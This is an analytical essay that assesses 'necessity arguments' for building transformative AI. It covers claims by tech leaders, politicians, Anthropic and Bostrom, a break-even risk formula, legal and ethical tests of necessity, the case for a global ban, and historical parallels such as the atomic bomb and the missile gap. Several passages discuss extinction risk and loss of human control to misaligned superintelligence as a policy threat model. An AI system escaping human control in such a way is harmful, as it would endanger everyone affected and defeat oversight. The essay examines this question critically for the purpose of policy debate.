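# Necessity arguments for building transformative AI and how to assess them

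## What a necessity argument for AI claims, and who makes one

A necessity argument for artificial intelligence is the claim that some catastrophe is likely and that only very advanced AI would prevent it. Heads of AI companies, investors, politicians and at least one prominent philosopher make such arguments. The catastrophes they name include runaway warming, national bankruptcy, a Chinese victory in a technological contest, and the ordinary deaths that better medicine might prevent. These arguments affect how much danger from AI itself people are willing to accept, because even a very risky technology can look like the cautious choice if the alternative is ruin.

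Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a clear necessity argument in a TIME magazine interview, Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that a technology as transformative as AI was on its way. He compared AI to the cavalry and said, "I think we need the cavalry today." On climate change, for example, he did not expect people to act together fast enough to do anything meaningful, so the remaining option was new technology, some of it developed with AI's help.

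### Two kinds of AI, three kinds of argument

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond human ability. Most speakers use one of those two terms instead, but the distinction between them rarely matters to the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) declines to give a precise boundary between them, since his argument doesn't depend on it.

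Narrow AI is AI for a particular task, such as forecasting power demand or predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold does the latter, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it. Speakers do not always make clear which kind of AI they mean. Hassabis's phrase about the climate was "AI assisted technologies", which could include narrow systems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that he would bet on AI to solve the climate problem. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus complained that Schmidt had conflated the power-hungry systems that generate text and video with the specialized ones that might actually help.

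Elon Musk made one of the purest necessity arguments on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, when he said of AI and robots, "Nothing else will solve the national debt." Hassabis made a benefit argument, a claim that AI would do good, when he told Perrigo that AI, done responsibly, will be "the most beneficial technology ever invented". Someone can accept that claim and still think the world would manage without AI.

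An inevitability argument is a claim that someone will build transformative AI whatever any one actor does. Musk has made this argument too. In late 2025, Fox Business quoted him on the spread of AI and robotics in *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive US debt crisis*: "I think this would happen without me, whether I like it or not." He added that he was predicting this future, not calling it good.

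Different facts would count against each argument. If a cheaper remedy were found for the national debt, Musk's necessity argument would fail, but the benefits of AI would not change. If governments showed that they could stop AI development, the inevitability argument would fail, but the debt would still need paying. Speakers often switch between these arguments without saying so. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI "can save lives – if we let it", which is a benefit argument. In the next paragraph, he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

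### The catastrophes and the people who name them

Schmidt made his remark about the climate on October 1, 2024, at a summit on AI and energy in Washington. Business Insider reported that the presenters pressed him on whether the industry could meet its energy needs without disregarding conservation goals. According to TechSpot, he answered that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it". Because he expected conservation to fail, he preferred to let AI grow and hope that it would solve the problem.

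Musk reasoned in a similar way about the US national debt. In February 2026, Fortune put the debt at $38.5 trillion and annual interest at about $1 trillion, more than the military budget. Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting effort, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that even obvious waste was extremely hard to cut. He had hoped the cuts would slow the country's slide into bankruptcy until AI and robots could make the economy grow fast enough to carry the debt.

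Hassabis, Schmidt and Musk all doubt that people will adopt the ordinary remedies, such as countries cutting emissions together or Congress changing taxes and spending. None of them says these remedies are physically impossible. When they call AI the only way out, or the best one, they mean the only or best way that does not depend on politics going well.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of Donald Trump, argues that progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, excerpted at length in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he defined the middle class as the people who expect their children to do better than themselves. He said a society is no longer middle-class once that expectation collapses. He added that existing institutions are all built on the expectation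 of growth, and that society "unravels" if growth doesn't return. In the same interview, he called the alternative to trying AI "total stagnation" (quoted in Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*).

Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He writes that growth has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that populations are shrinking across the developed world and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth, and that a society that stops growing ends in "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Up to that point he is writing about technology in general. He introduces AI later, calling it a "universal problem solver".

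Claims about rivals come mostly from government. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected several in *The AI Race Isn't Real* in order to argue against them. Vice President JD Vance feared that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI in the hands of the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, warned that a United States behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere". In his epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls American technological dominance "a national security imperative". Vance has since sounded warier of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his unease about some of its uses, but that doesn't amount to retracting what he said about China.

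*Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains why Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, exists. Anthropic thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it because it believes that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should lead rather than less careful competitors.

In these last two cases, it matters who builds the AI. Anyone's AI might cure a disease or design a better battery, but Vance wants American AI, and Anthropic wants AI from companies like itself. If nobody built transformative AI, China could not use it to dominate anyone, and a careless company could not release it. Both claims therefore need an inevitability argument, and Anthropic states its own openly with the word "regardless".

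Bostrom and Andreessen make the claim about death and disease. Bostrom is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since disease, aging and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He argues from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work.

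| Catastrophe | Who names it | Date | Exact wording | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Demis Hassabis, to Perrigo | 2025 | No solution "in any other way, other than more technology, including AI assisted technologies" | He runs Google's AI laboratory, and AGI is his life's goal |
| Climate change | Eric Schmidt, in TechSpot | October 2024 | "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem" | He has large holdings in AI companies and founded an AI drone company |
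| National bankruptcy | Elon Musk, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | February 2026 | "it's the only thing that could solve the national debt" | He sells AI models and plans to sell robots |
| Stagnation | Peter Thiel, in New Savanna | June 2025 | "It's the only thing we have." | He invests in AI |
| A rival's victory | JD Vance, in Arbel and Tokson | Quoted May 2026 | "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | Support for his administration's light regulation of AI |
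| A rival's victory | Donald Trump, in the plan from the White House | July 2025 | "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Support for the same policy |
| Death and disease | Bostrom | 2026 | "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" | Like everyone now alive, a much longer life if he is right |
| Death and disease | Andreessen | October 2023 | "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" | His venture firm invests in AI companies |
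| Less careful developers | Anthropic | January 2026 | "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" | It sells AI models, and the claim justifies its existence |

### Only remedy or best bet

Musk's claim is the strongest of these. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI and robots would "help solve" the debt, then corrected himself and said they were the only thing that could. He put the chance of national bankruptcy without them at "1000%".

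Thiel's "only thing we have" is a good deal weaker than it sounds. In the same answer, as New Savanna reproduces it, he said he was not sure AI was enough to end the stagnation. His rough guess was something on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which he estimated added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. AI of that size would not count as transformative. By December 2025 he had put the point conditionally in The Spectator's *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'* (2025), saying that if society has no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". He also said there that AI was not big enough to solve the budget deficit, a point on which he and Musk disagree, though both are wealthy technologists with money in AI.

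Schmidt and Anthropic both use the word "bet". A person can bet on AI because they think it has better odds than the alternatives, without thinking that every alternative will fail. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made this kind of comparison when he asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

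Bostrom's position is among the most carefully weighed, although his slogan is the most alarming line in the table. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and who might do well to wait for a better surgeon. In many versions of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He grants that the danger from AI is substantial and asks how much of it is worth accepting.

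So a critic has to know which claim a proponent is making. One workable alternative refutes the claim that AI is the only remedy, but it might not refute the case for betting on AI, because AI could still have the better odds. To answer that case, a critic has to compare the chances and the losses on both sides.

### What a speaker's interest does to a claim

Nearly everyone in the table would gain if the public believed their arguments. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Nutso Comments on US National Debt & Robots* (2026) connects Musk's warning to Tesla's plans. The company is replacing its Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, with one for its Optimus robot. According to Disconnect, Schmidt funds the think tank that hosted the summit where he spoke. In January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted on its website Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with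 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded conversation about Andreessen's manifesto.

When a listener hears someone assert a claim, they should multiply their prior odds that it is true by the probability that the speaker would assert it if it were true, divided by the probability that he would assert it if it were false. This ratio may be well above one for a knowledgeable speaker with nothing at stake. It is close to one for a speaker who would make the claim either way because he sells robots, so his assertion should leave the odds roughly unchanged rather than lower them.

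By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Thiel invests in AI, so his doubt that it can fix the deficit is an example.

A speaker may also have held the belief before acquiring the interest. Hassabis told Perrigo that he has worked on AI all his life because he thinks it could do more good than any other invention. If so, his belief came before his job. An outsider can rarely tell which came first, but doesn't need to, because anyone can examine the reasons a speaker gives, such as the cost of servicing the national debt.

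A speaker's interests are most useful for deciding what to check. Someone with a product to sell has good reason to describe the problem accurately but say little about other solutions, so a listener should check those first. Marcus treats Schmidt in about this way. He says that Schmidt's stake in AI companies is a conflict of interest to take seriously, but he gives it one sentence and spends the rest of his essay on whether the bet is a good one. Marcus also has a position to protect, as the author of *Taming Silicon Valley*, so his objections to Schmidt need the same checking.

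## How to break a necessity claim into premises that can be tested

A necessity claim combines several predictions. When Musk says that nothing except AI and robots can solve the national debt, he is predicting a bankruptcy, the effect of a technology, the failure of every other remedy, and the order in which these things will happen. Some of these predictions could be right and others wrong, so it helps to assess them separately.

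1. **How likely is the catastrophe if nobody builds transformative AI, and by when?** This probability is the baseline risk. It describes a world that goes on changing, in which people still invent things, pass laws and make mistakes. Opponents of AI sometimes treat that world as safe. Bostrom objects, fairly, that the choice is really "between different risky trajectories".

2. **Would transformative AI prevent it?** A proponent should be able to name the mechanism, such as a cheaper battery or faster growth. More intelligence helps most when nobody knows what to do, and less when people know and won't do it. AI could also make things worse before it makes them better. Bostrom worries that specialized systems on the way to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war.

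3. **Would anything less do?** Candidates include narrow AI, a change of policy, more money, or some mixture of these. Even Bostrom allows that an effective treatment for aging might come from specialized AI or from ordinary medical research, and that people could then afford to wait much longer for AGI.

4. **Would the AI arrive, and would people use it, in time?** Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines have to pass long clinical trials and then reach the whole world. A drug designed by a superintelligence would face the same trials unless regulators changed the rules. Schmidt and Hassabis expect politics to block the ordinary remedies for climate change, but a power plant designed by AI needs permits and funding too.

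5. **Is the AI risk smaller than the risk it removes?** This takes some arithmetic, set out below.

6. **Does this actor's building change the outcome?** If someone will build transformative AI anyway, a cure or a better battery will arrive whether or not any particular company takes part. Musk has said that AI and robotics would spread without him. If so, his own companies aren't necessary to save the country from its debt, even if AI is. Only claims about who builds it, like those of Vance and Anthropic, escape this problem.

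### The break-even risk

Let b be the baseline risk of catastrophe and e the share of it that AI would remove. If b is 10% and e is 50%, AI would cut the baseline risk from 10% to 5%. Let a be the share that the best alternative would remove, and let x be the AI risk.

People who build the AI avoid disaster only if two things go well. The AI must not cause a catastrophe itself, which has probability 1 − x, and whatever remains of the original danger must not strike, which has probability 1 − b(1 − e). People who rely on the alternative avoid disaster with probability 1 − b(1 − a). Building therefore gives the better chance if

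(1 − x)(1 − b(1 − e)) > 1 − b(1 − a).

Solving for x gives

x < b(e − a) / (1 − b(1 − e)).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. With b at 10%, e at 50% and no alternative, it is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 5.3%. If some policy would remove 30% of the danger, the numerator falls to 0.02 and the break-even risk to 2.1%. Even a policy that leaves 70% of the danger in place therefore cuts the AI risk that builders could justify by more than half. If the alternative works as well as the AI, no AI risk is worth taking.

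| Baseline risk (b) | Share AI removes (e) | Break-even risk, no alternative | Break-even risk, alternative removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 47% | 32% |

The last column somewhat understates the case for building AI, since a country can both build it and adopt the policy. In that case, e should be the share of the danger that the two remove together. If the policy removes 30% of a 10% danger and AI then halves what is left, together they remove 65%, and the break-even risk is 3.6%.

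If avoiding the catastrophe is all that counts, the break-even risk can't exceed b, however good the AI is, because building leaves people with at most a 1 − x chance of avoiding disaster and not building leaves them with at least 1 − b. Someone who puts the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic at 5% can't use it to justify a 10% risk from AI. To justify a risk above 5%, they would need to count some further benefit, such as the centuries of extra life in Bostrom's models of when to launch.

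Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the dangers are independent, and they may not be. A world close to war might also build AI carelessly. Some of the AI risk would then fall on futures that were going to end badly anyway, so it would add less to the total risk than it seems to. In the example with no alternative, the break-even risk would be 10% if the two dangers overlapped completely and 5% if they never coincided. The ceiling of b holds either way, because it doesn't depend on multiplying the probabilities.

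The formula also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. That is reasonable for comparing a pandemic and an AI that would each kill everyone, but not for comparing human extinction with a national bankruptcy. If the AI catastrophe would be k times as bad, k replaces the 1 at the start of the denominator. If k is 10, the 5.3% in the example drops to 0.5%.

Strong wording greatly changes the result. Musk's "1000%" and "only thing" amount to setting b at 100% and a at zero. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the break-even risk is then 100%, even if the AI would only slightly reduce the danger, because people who are certain to be ruined have nothing to lose. If the AI catastrophe is a hundred times worse than bankruptcy, the break-even risk is at most 1%.

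### How ethics and law treat pleas of necessity

Philosophers who write about self-defense have had to work out what "necessary" means when some options are more likely to work than others. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Seth Lazar thinks a defender should compare the options in pairs and decide whether the extra safety justifies the extra harm. In his example, a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. Lazar rejects the everyday idea that harm is necessary when nothing less harmful could avert the threat, because the defender would then have to try disarming her even if the chance of success were only 0.1. He also rejects letting the defender choose whatever is most likely to work, because the defender could then kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success.

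A proponent of AI therefore needs to show more than that AI would work slightly better than the alternative. The relevant comparison is the term e − a in the formula.

Lazar also separates necessity from proportionality. A defensive harm is proportionate if it is justified compared with doing nothing, but to be necessary it must also be justified compared with every less harmful option. In the worked example, a 4% AI risk would be proportionate because it is below 5.3%. If a policy could remove 30% of the danger instead, that risk would be unnecessary. Someone who compares AI only with inaction has at best shown that the risk is proportionate.

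The comparison with self-defense is too favorable to AI developers in one respect. An attacker's interests count for less because she poses the threat, but most of the people AI would endanger are bystanders.

International law also has a plea of necessity, which the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001 in Article 25 of its Articles on State Responsibility. A state can use the plea to excuse breaking an international obligation only if its act was "the only way" to protect an essential interest "against a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the peril can't use the plea.

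Building AI doesn't usually break a treaty, so Article 25 is useful here only as a standard of argument. It is stricter than the formula about alternatives, because a state that had another lawful option can't excuse itself on the grounds that the option cost more. The word "imminent" also means the claim must include a date, as in question 1.

The rule that bars states from pleading necessity when they contributed to the peril has no counterpart in the six questions. It would count against a company that helped start a race and then cited its rivals' speed as a reason to hurry, and against an industry whose data centers add to emissions and which offers AI as the cure for warming. Their share of the blame weakens their excuse and gives everyone else a reason to ask whether the company or industry could stop adding to the danger. It doesn't change the probabilities, though, and building might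 still be the best option left.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer applies a similar standard to war. He argues that in a "supreme emergency" a country may override the rights of innocent people, but only if the danger is both close and exceptionally horrifying in kind. Winston Churchill used the phrase in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped iron ore. Walzer thinks Churchill spoke too soon, because Britain was hoping for a quick advantage, not staving off defeat. He accepts that the emergency was real after France fell in 1940, when the danger from the same enemy had become imminent.

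### Four common errors

Speakers often go from saying that superintelligent AI would help to saying that it is needed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, maps an argument used by five speakers. It holds that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that superintelligent AI could identify, neutralize or solve them. Neither premise addresses other remedies or deadlines, so the argument supports only the claim that superintelligence would be beneficial. Anyone who concludes that humanity needs it has added a premise. A sign of this error is that the reasons contain "can" or "could" while the conclusion contains "must" or "only". Musk made this jump when he corrected "help solve" to "the only thing".

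Another error is to compare AI with a world that never changes. People usually make it by extending a present-day figure into the future, such as multiplying today's daily deaths by the length of a delay, without allowing for new drugs or new dangers. Opponents make the same mistake when they assume that a world without AI would stay as safe as it is now.

Evidence about narrow AI often stands in for evidence about transformative AI. Readers can spot this when an argument describes only the past successes of specialized systems, but uses the future tense for the system the speaker wants to build. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up biology, but it is also an example of something less than transformative AI doing useful work, so it raises a at least as clearly as it raises e.

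Some claims have no date by which they could fail. For example, Thiel warns that society "unravels" if growth doesn't return. A decade of slow growth without collapse wouldn't refute this, because he could always say the collapse was still to come.

### Is a global ban necessary?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a necessity claim of their own. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whoever built it. One reckless project could therefore end the human race even if most developers were careful, so only a worldwide halt would be enough. Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the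 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a related claim, that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments".

Here the catastrophe is a misaligned superintelligence and the remedy is the ban. Supporters have the most evidence on question 1, the likelihood of the catastrophe. The same proposal cites the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when states would agree to a moratorium, puts median forecasts of extinction at around 5%. It uses 15% for catastrophe more broadly,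 including a permanent loss of human control.

These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they fall far short of Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty, but the case against building doesn't need near certainty. In the worked example, where AI would halve a 10% danger, both 15% and 20% are well above the break-even risk of 5.3%. Even 5% is too much if an alternative could remove 30% of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who think the experts' warnings are probably unfounded should pay attention to them. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares hoping that the danger never appears to driving toward a cliff and trusting that the car will run out of gas first.

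But showing that building is too dangerous doesn't show that a ban is necessary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the policy conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs two further premises, which correspond to questions 3 and 4: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. The paper judges that the book argues for both "far less fully" than for the danger.

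On question 3, governments could try licensing, mandatory tests before deployment, or a pause once AGI exists. They could coordinate globally on any of these, so even a conclusive argument for global coordination would not by itself justify a ban. Supporters of a ban can answer that the milder measures all depend on someone recognizing a dangerous system before it acts, and that nobody knows how to do that reliably. That reply is strong if catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risk is closer to Bengio's 20%, a measure that halved it with few drawbacks would be a serious alternative to a ban.

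If superintelligence is close, a treaty that takes years to negotiate may come too late. If it is distant, governments have time to try milder measures first, although supporters of a treaty can fairly say that nobody will know the date in advance and that negotiations have to start sometime.

Whether the ban would work depends largely on enforcement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reproduces a draft treaty under which each party would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in countries that hadn't joined. Inspectors would need to find secret projects, and members would need to deter outsiders without starting a war. Under question 5, the risk of such a war counts against the ban, as does the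 delay to cures.

Question 6 is easier to answer for a treaty than for a single country that stops alone, because a treaty would also bind that country's rivals. Even a single country's restraint might not be futile. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading state sometimes pauses because it fears catastrophe, though under other assumptions fear of a rival's lead keeps both states racing. The case for a ban requires that governments can stop powerful AI from coming, while Anthropic's argument assumes they can't. If they can, Anthropic loses its stated reason for building, but if they can't, the ban fails on question 2 because it wouldn't prevent the catastrophe.

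## Four earlier necessity claims and how they turned out

The six questions also apply to old claims whose outcomes are known. The four cases below concern wheat, the atomic bomb, long-range missiles and biological weapons. They can show how a necessity claim goes wrong and whether anyone could have noticed at the time. They don't provide a base rate for how often such claims come true, because all four are famous and nobody keeps a list of the forgotten ones.

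### Wheat and nitrogen

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist Sir William Crookes warned that Britain and all civilized nations "stand in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat, a number growing by about 6.5 million a year. He calculated that if every wheat-growing country extended its fields to the limit, the new land would feed the increase only until 1931. Farmers would then have to raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20, which would take about 12 million tons of nitrate fertilizer a year. Chile, the main source, exported 1.2 million tons, and at the higher rate its deposits would last no more than four years.

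Crookes's remedy was for chemists to learn to "fix" nitrogen, turning the inert gas in the air into compounds that plants can use. As a proponent should, he went through the alternatives. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, and guano had nearly run out. Clover adds nitrogen to the soil, but growing it too frequently left land barren. Nobody had an effective way to turn sewage into fertilizer on a large scale. He was much less careful about other grains, and his case that only one remedy existed rested partly on a prejudice about diet. "We are born wheat-eaters," he told his audience, and he feared that without fixed nitrogen the "great Caucasian race" would lose its place to peoples who ate rice and maize.

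He was also a chemist recommending a chemical solution, and he favored a method he had demonstrated himself, which used electricity to burn nitrogen from the air. He thought Niagara Falls alone could power the production of all 12 million tons. At his own figure of 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, this would have taken about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, roughly four times the capacity of all the power stations at Niagara today.

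A different method worked. In July 1909 Fritz Haber showed chemists from the German company BASF that he could make ammonia continuously from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. Carl Bosch turned the experiment into an industrial process, and commercial production began in September 1913, according to the geographer Vaclav Smil (1999). *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that Haber–Bosch nitrogen was feeding 48% of humanity in 2008. The estimate assumes that without it, other improvements would still have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Smil's estimate for 1999 was almost two-fifths. He also argued that even the most thorough recycling of waste and planting of legumes could not supply enough nitrogen for poor, crowded countries. Crookes's claim that nothing less would be enough has therefore held up well over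 a century.

Crookes got the date of the shortage wrong. In 1931 Sir John Russell, in *The Changing Outlook in Agriculture*, told the same association that Crookes's figures had been "remarkably accurate", and that the world would be starving if science and farming had stood still since 1898. Instead, the world had far more food than it could sell, and farmers were going bankrupt. Nitrogen from the air had helped, but Russell gave more of the credit to tractors, combine harvesters and new varieties of wheat that suited the Canadian prairies and dry parts of Australia. Crookes had considered both countries and expected little from either. He had compared his remedy with a world in which nothing else improved.

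A skeptical listener in 1898 could have found reason to doubt the date. Crookes took his figures for the effect of nitrate on wheat from the field experiments of Sir John Lawes and Sir Henry Gilbert, who did not share his anxiety, according to *Science and Food Supply* (1930), an article in Nature.

Crookes never weighed the dangers of his remedy against its benefits, although he knew that explosives need the same nitrogen compounds as wheat. He listed "the extinction of gunpowder" among the consequences of a nitrogen shortage. When the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, the Haber–Bosch process kept the German army supplied with explosives. Erisman and colleagues think this prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory. They also link Haber–Bosch nitrogen to 100–150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. That figure is best read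 as an upper limit on the harm, since armies would have fought many of those wars with whatever explosives they could get.

### The German bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would have one first. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe Germany's program in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out program. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Germany thus dropped out of the race just as the United States was beginning its full-scale effort.

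Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed* (2018) argues that Britain nearly knew during the war that Germany had no central nuclear weapons project. Some reactor designs use heavy water, and Germany got its supply from a plant at Vemork in Norway. By the summer of 1942, an informant there had told the British that the shipments were going to just two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig, which suggested scattered experiments rather than a central project. The British did not pass this on to the Americans. The evidence was thin, though, because it showed only where the heavy water went and could not reveal work that didn't need any. Preston (2017) describes Allied intelligence on the German program as fragmentary, and thinks the Allies could not rule out the threat until shortly before Germany surrendered.

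Belfield and Ruhl call the race a mistake but still think the scientists were right to start it in 1942, given what they knew. That seems correct. Even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was terrible, and the Allies were trying less drastic measures alongside the project. In February 1943, for example, Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the heavy-water equipment at Vemork.

By the end of 1944 the case was very different. The Alsos Mission, an Allied unit that followed the armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research, captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg that November. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. The following spring the mission dismantled an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

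Once the chance of a German bomb had fallen to almost nothing, it could no longer justify taking any serious risk to build an American one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, came to that conclusion and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, written some forty years later, he tried to explain why others who shared his original motive had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

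The argument about Japan was a new necessity claim, with its own baseline risk (the deaths in a longer war) and alternatives, such as a blockade or softer terms of surrender. Scientists who had joined to stop Hitler needed to assess it from the beginning, but the laboratory was already running and the bomb was almost ready. Security officers made open debate harder by forbidding Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

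Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Belfield and Ruhl put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The project also hastened the next nuclear danger, a Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Sputnik followed in October. Many American officials believed that the Soviets were pulling far ahead, and that only a crash program of American missiles would prevent nuclear blackmail or a surprise attack. In its *History of the ‘Missile Gap’* (1968), the CIA conceded that the official intelligence estimates of 1957–60 had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It said the cause was the impression Soviet achievements had made on estimators,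 politicians and the public. The agency was judging its own work, so its verdict deserves some caution.

The estimates are now public. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency had predicted the year before. In September 1961 the agencies issued a new joint estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Another joint estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), gives a later count.

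| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Joint estimate, October 1963 | 4, at one site | 105–120 |

The last row leaves out launchers at the Soviet test range. The figure of four is the total deployment of the first-generation missile, the only kind the Soviets had in the field in 1961. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who remembered the 1961 estimate as exactly four missiles. The declassified text gives the wider range in the table, but later evidence supported Ellsberg's number. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time, so the real gap was about ten to one in its favor.

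The estimators had been right that the Soviets could build ICBMs and wanted several hundred of them. But they had missed that in about 1958, according to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of the first model, which was too cumbersome for large-scale use, and wait for a better one. Meanwhile, Soviet propaganda "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

There were reasons to doubt the estimates before 1961. The Air Force's number was four times that of the Army and Navy, and the Air Force stood to gain most from a missile program. John F. Kennedy, who made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, learned at a CIA briefing that July that the agencies disagreed, according to Military Wiki. But even the lowest estimate, from the Army and Navy, was about twelve times too high. Satellite photographs settled the question by September 1961, when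 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, but had found only a handful of sites.

The same photographs confirmed that the Soviets had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The forecast for 1963, made once the analysts had good evidence, was about right. The Soviet Union was going to become able to devastate the United States with missiles, but the claim that it was already ahead, or soon would be, was false, and the argument for a crash program depended on that claim. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the program hastened the present situation, in which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

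### Biological weapons

In the fourth case the fear about the rival was justified. By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) describe in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. Richard Nixon gave up the American ones in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of its three depositaries. It then secretly expanded its own program, much of it through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat, and kept it going until the early 1990s.

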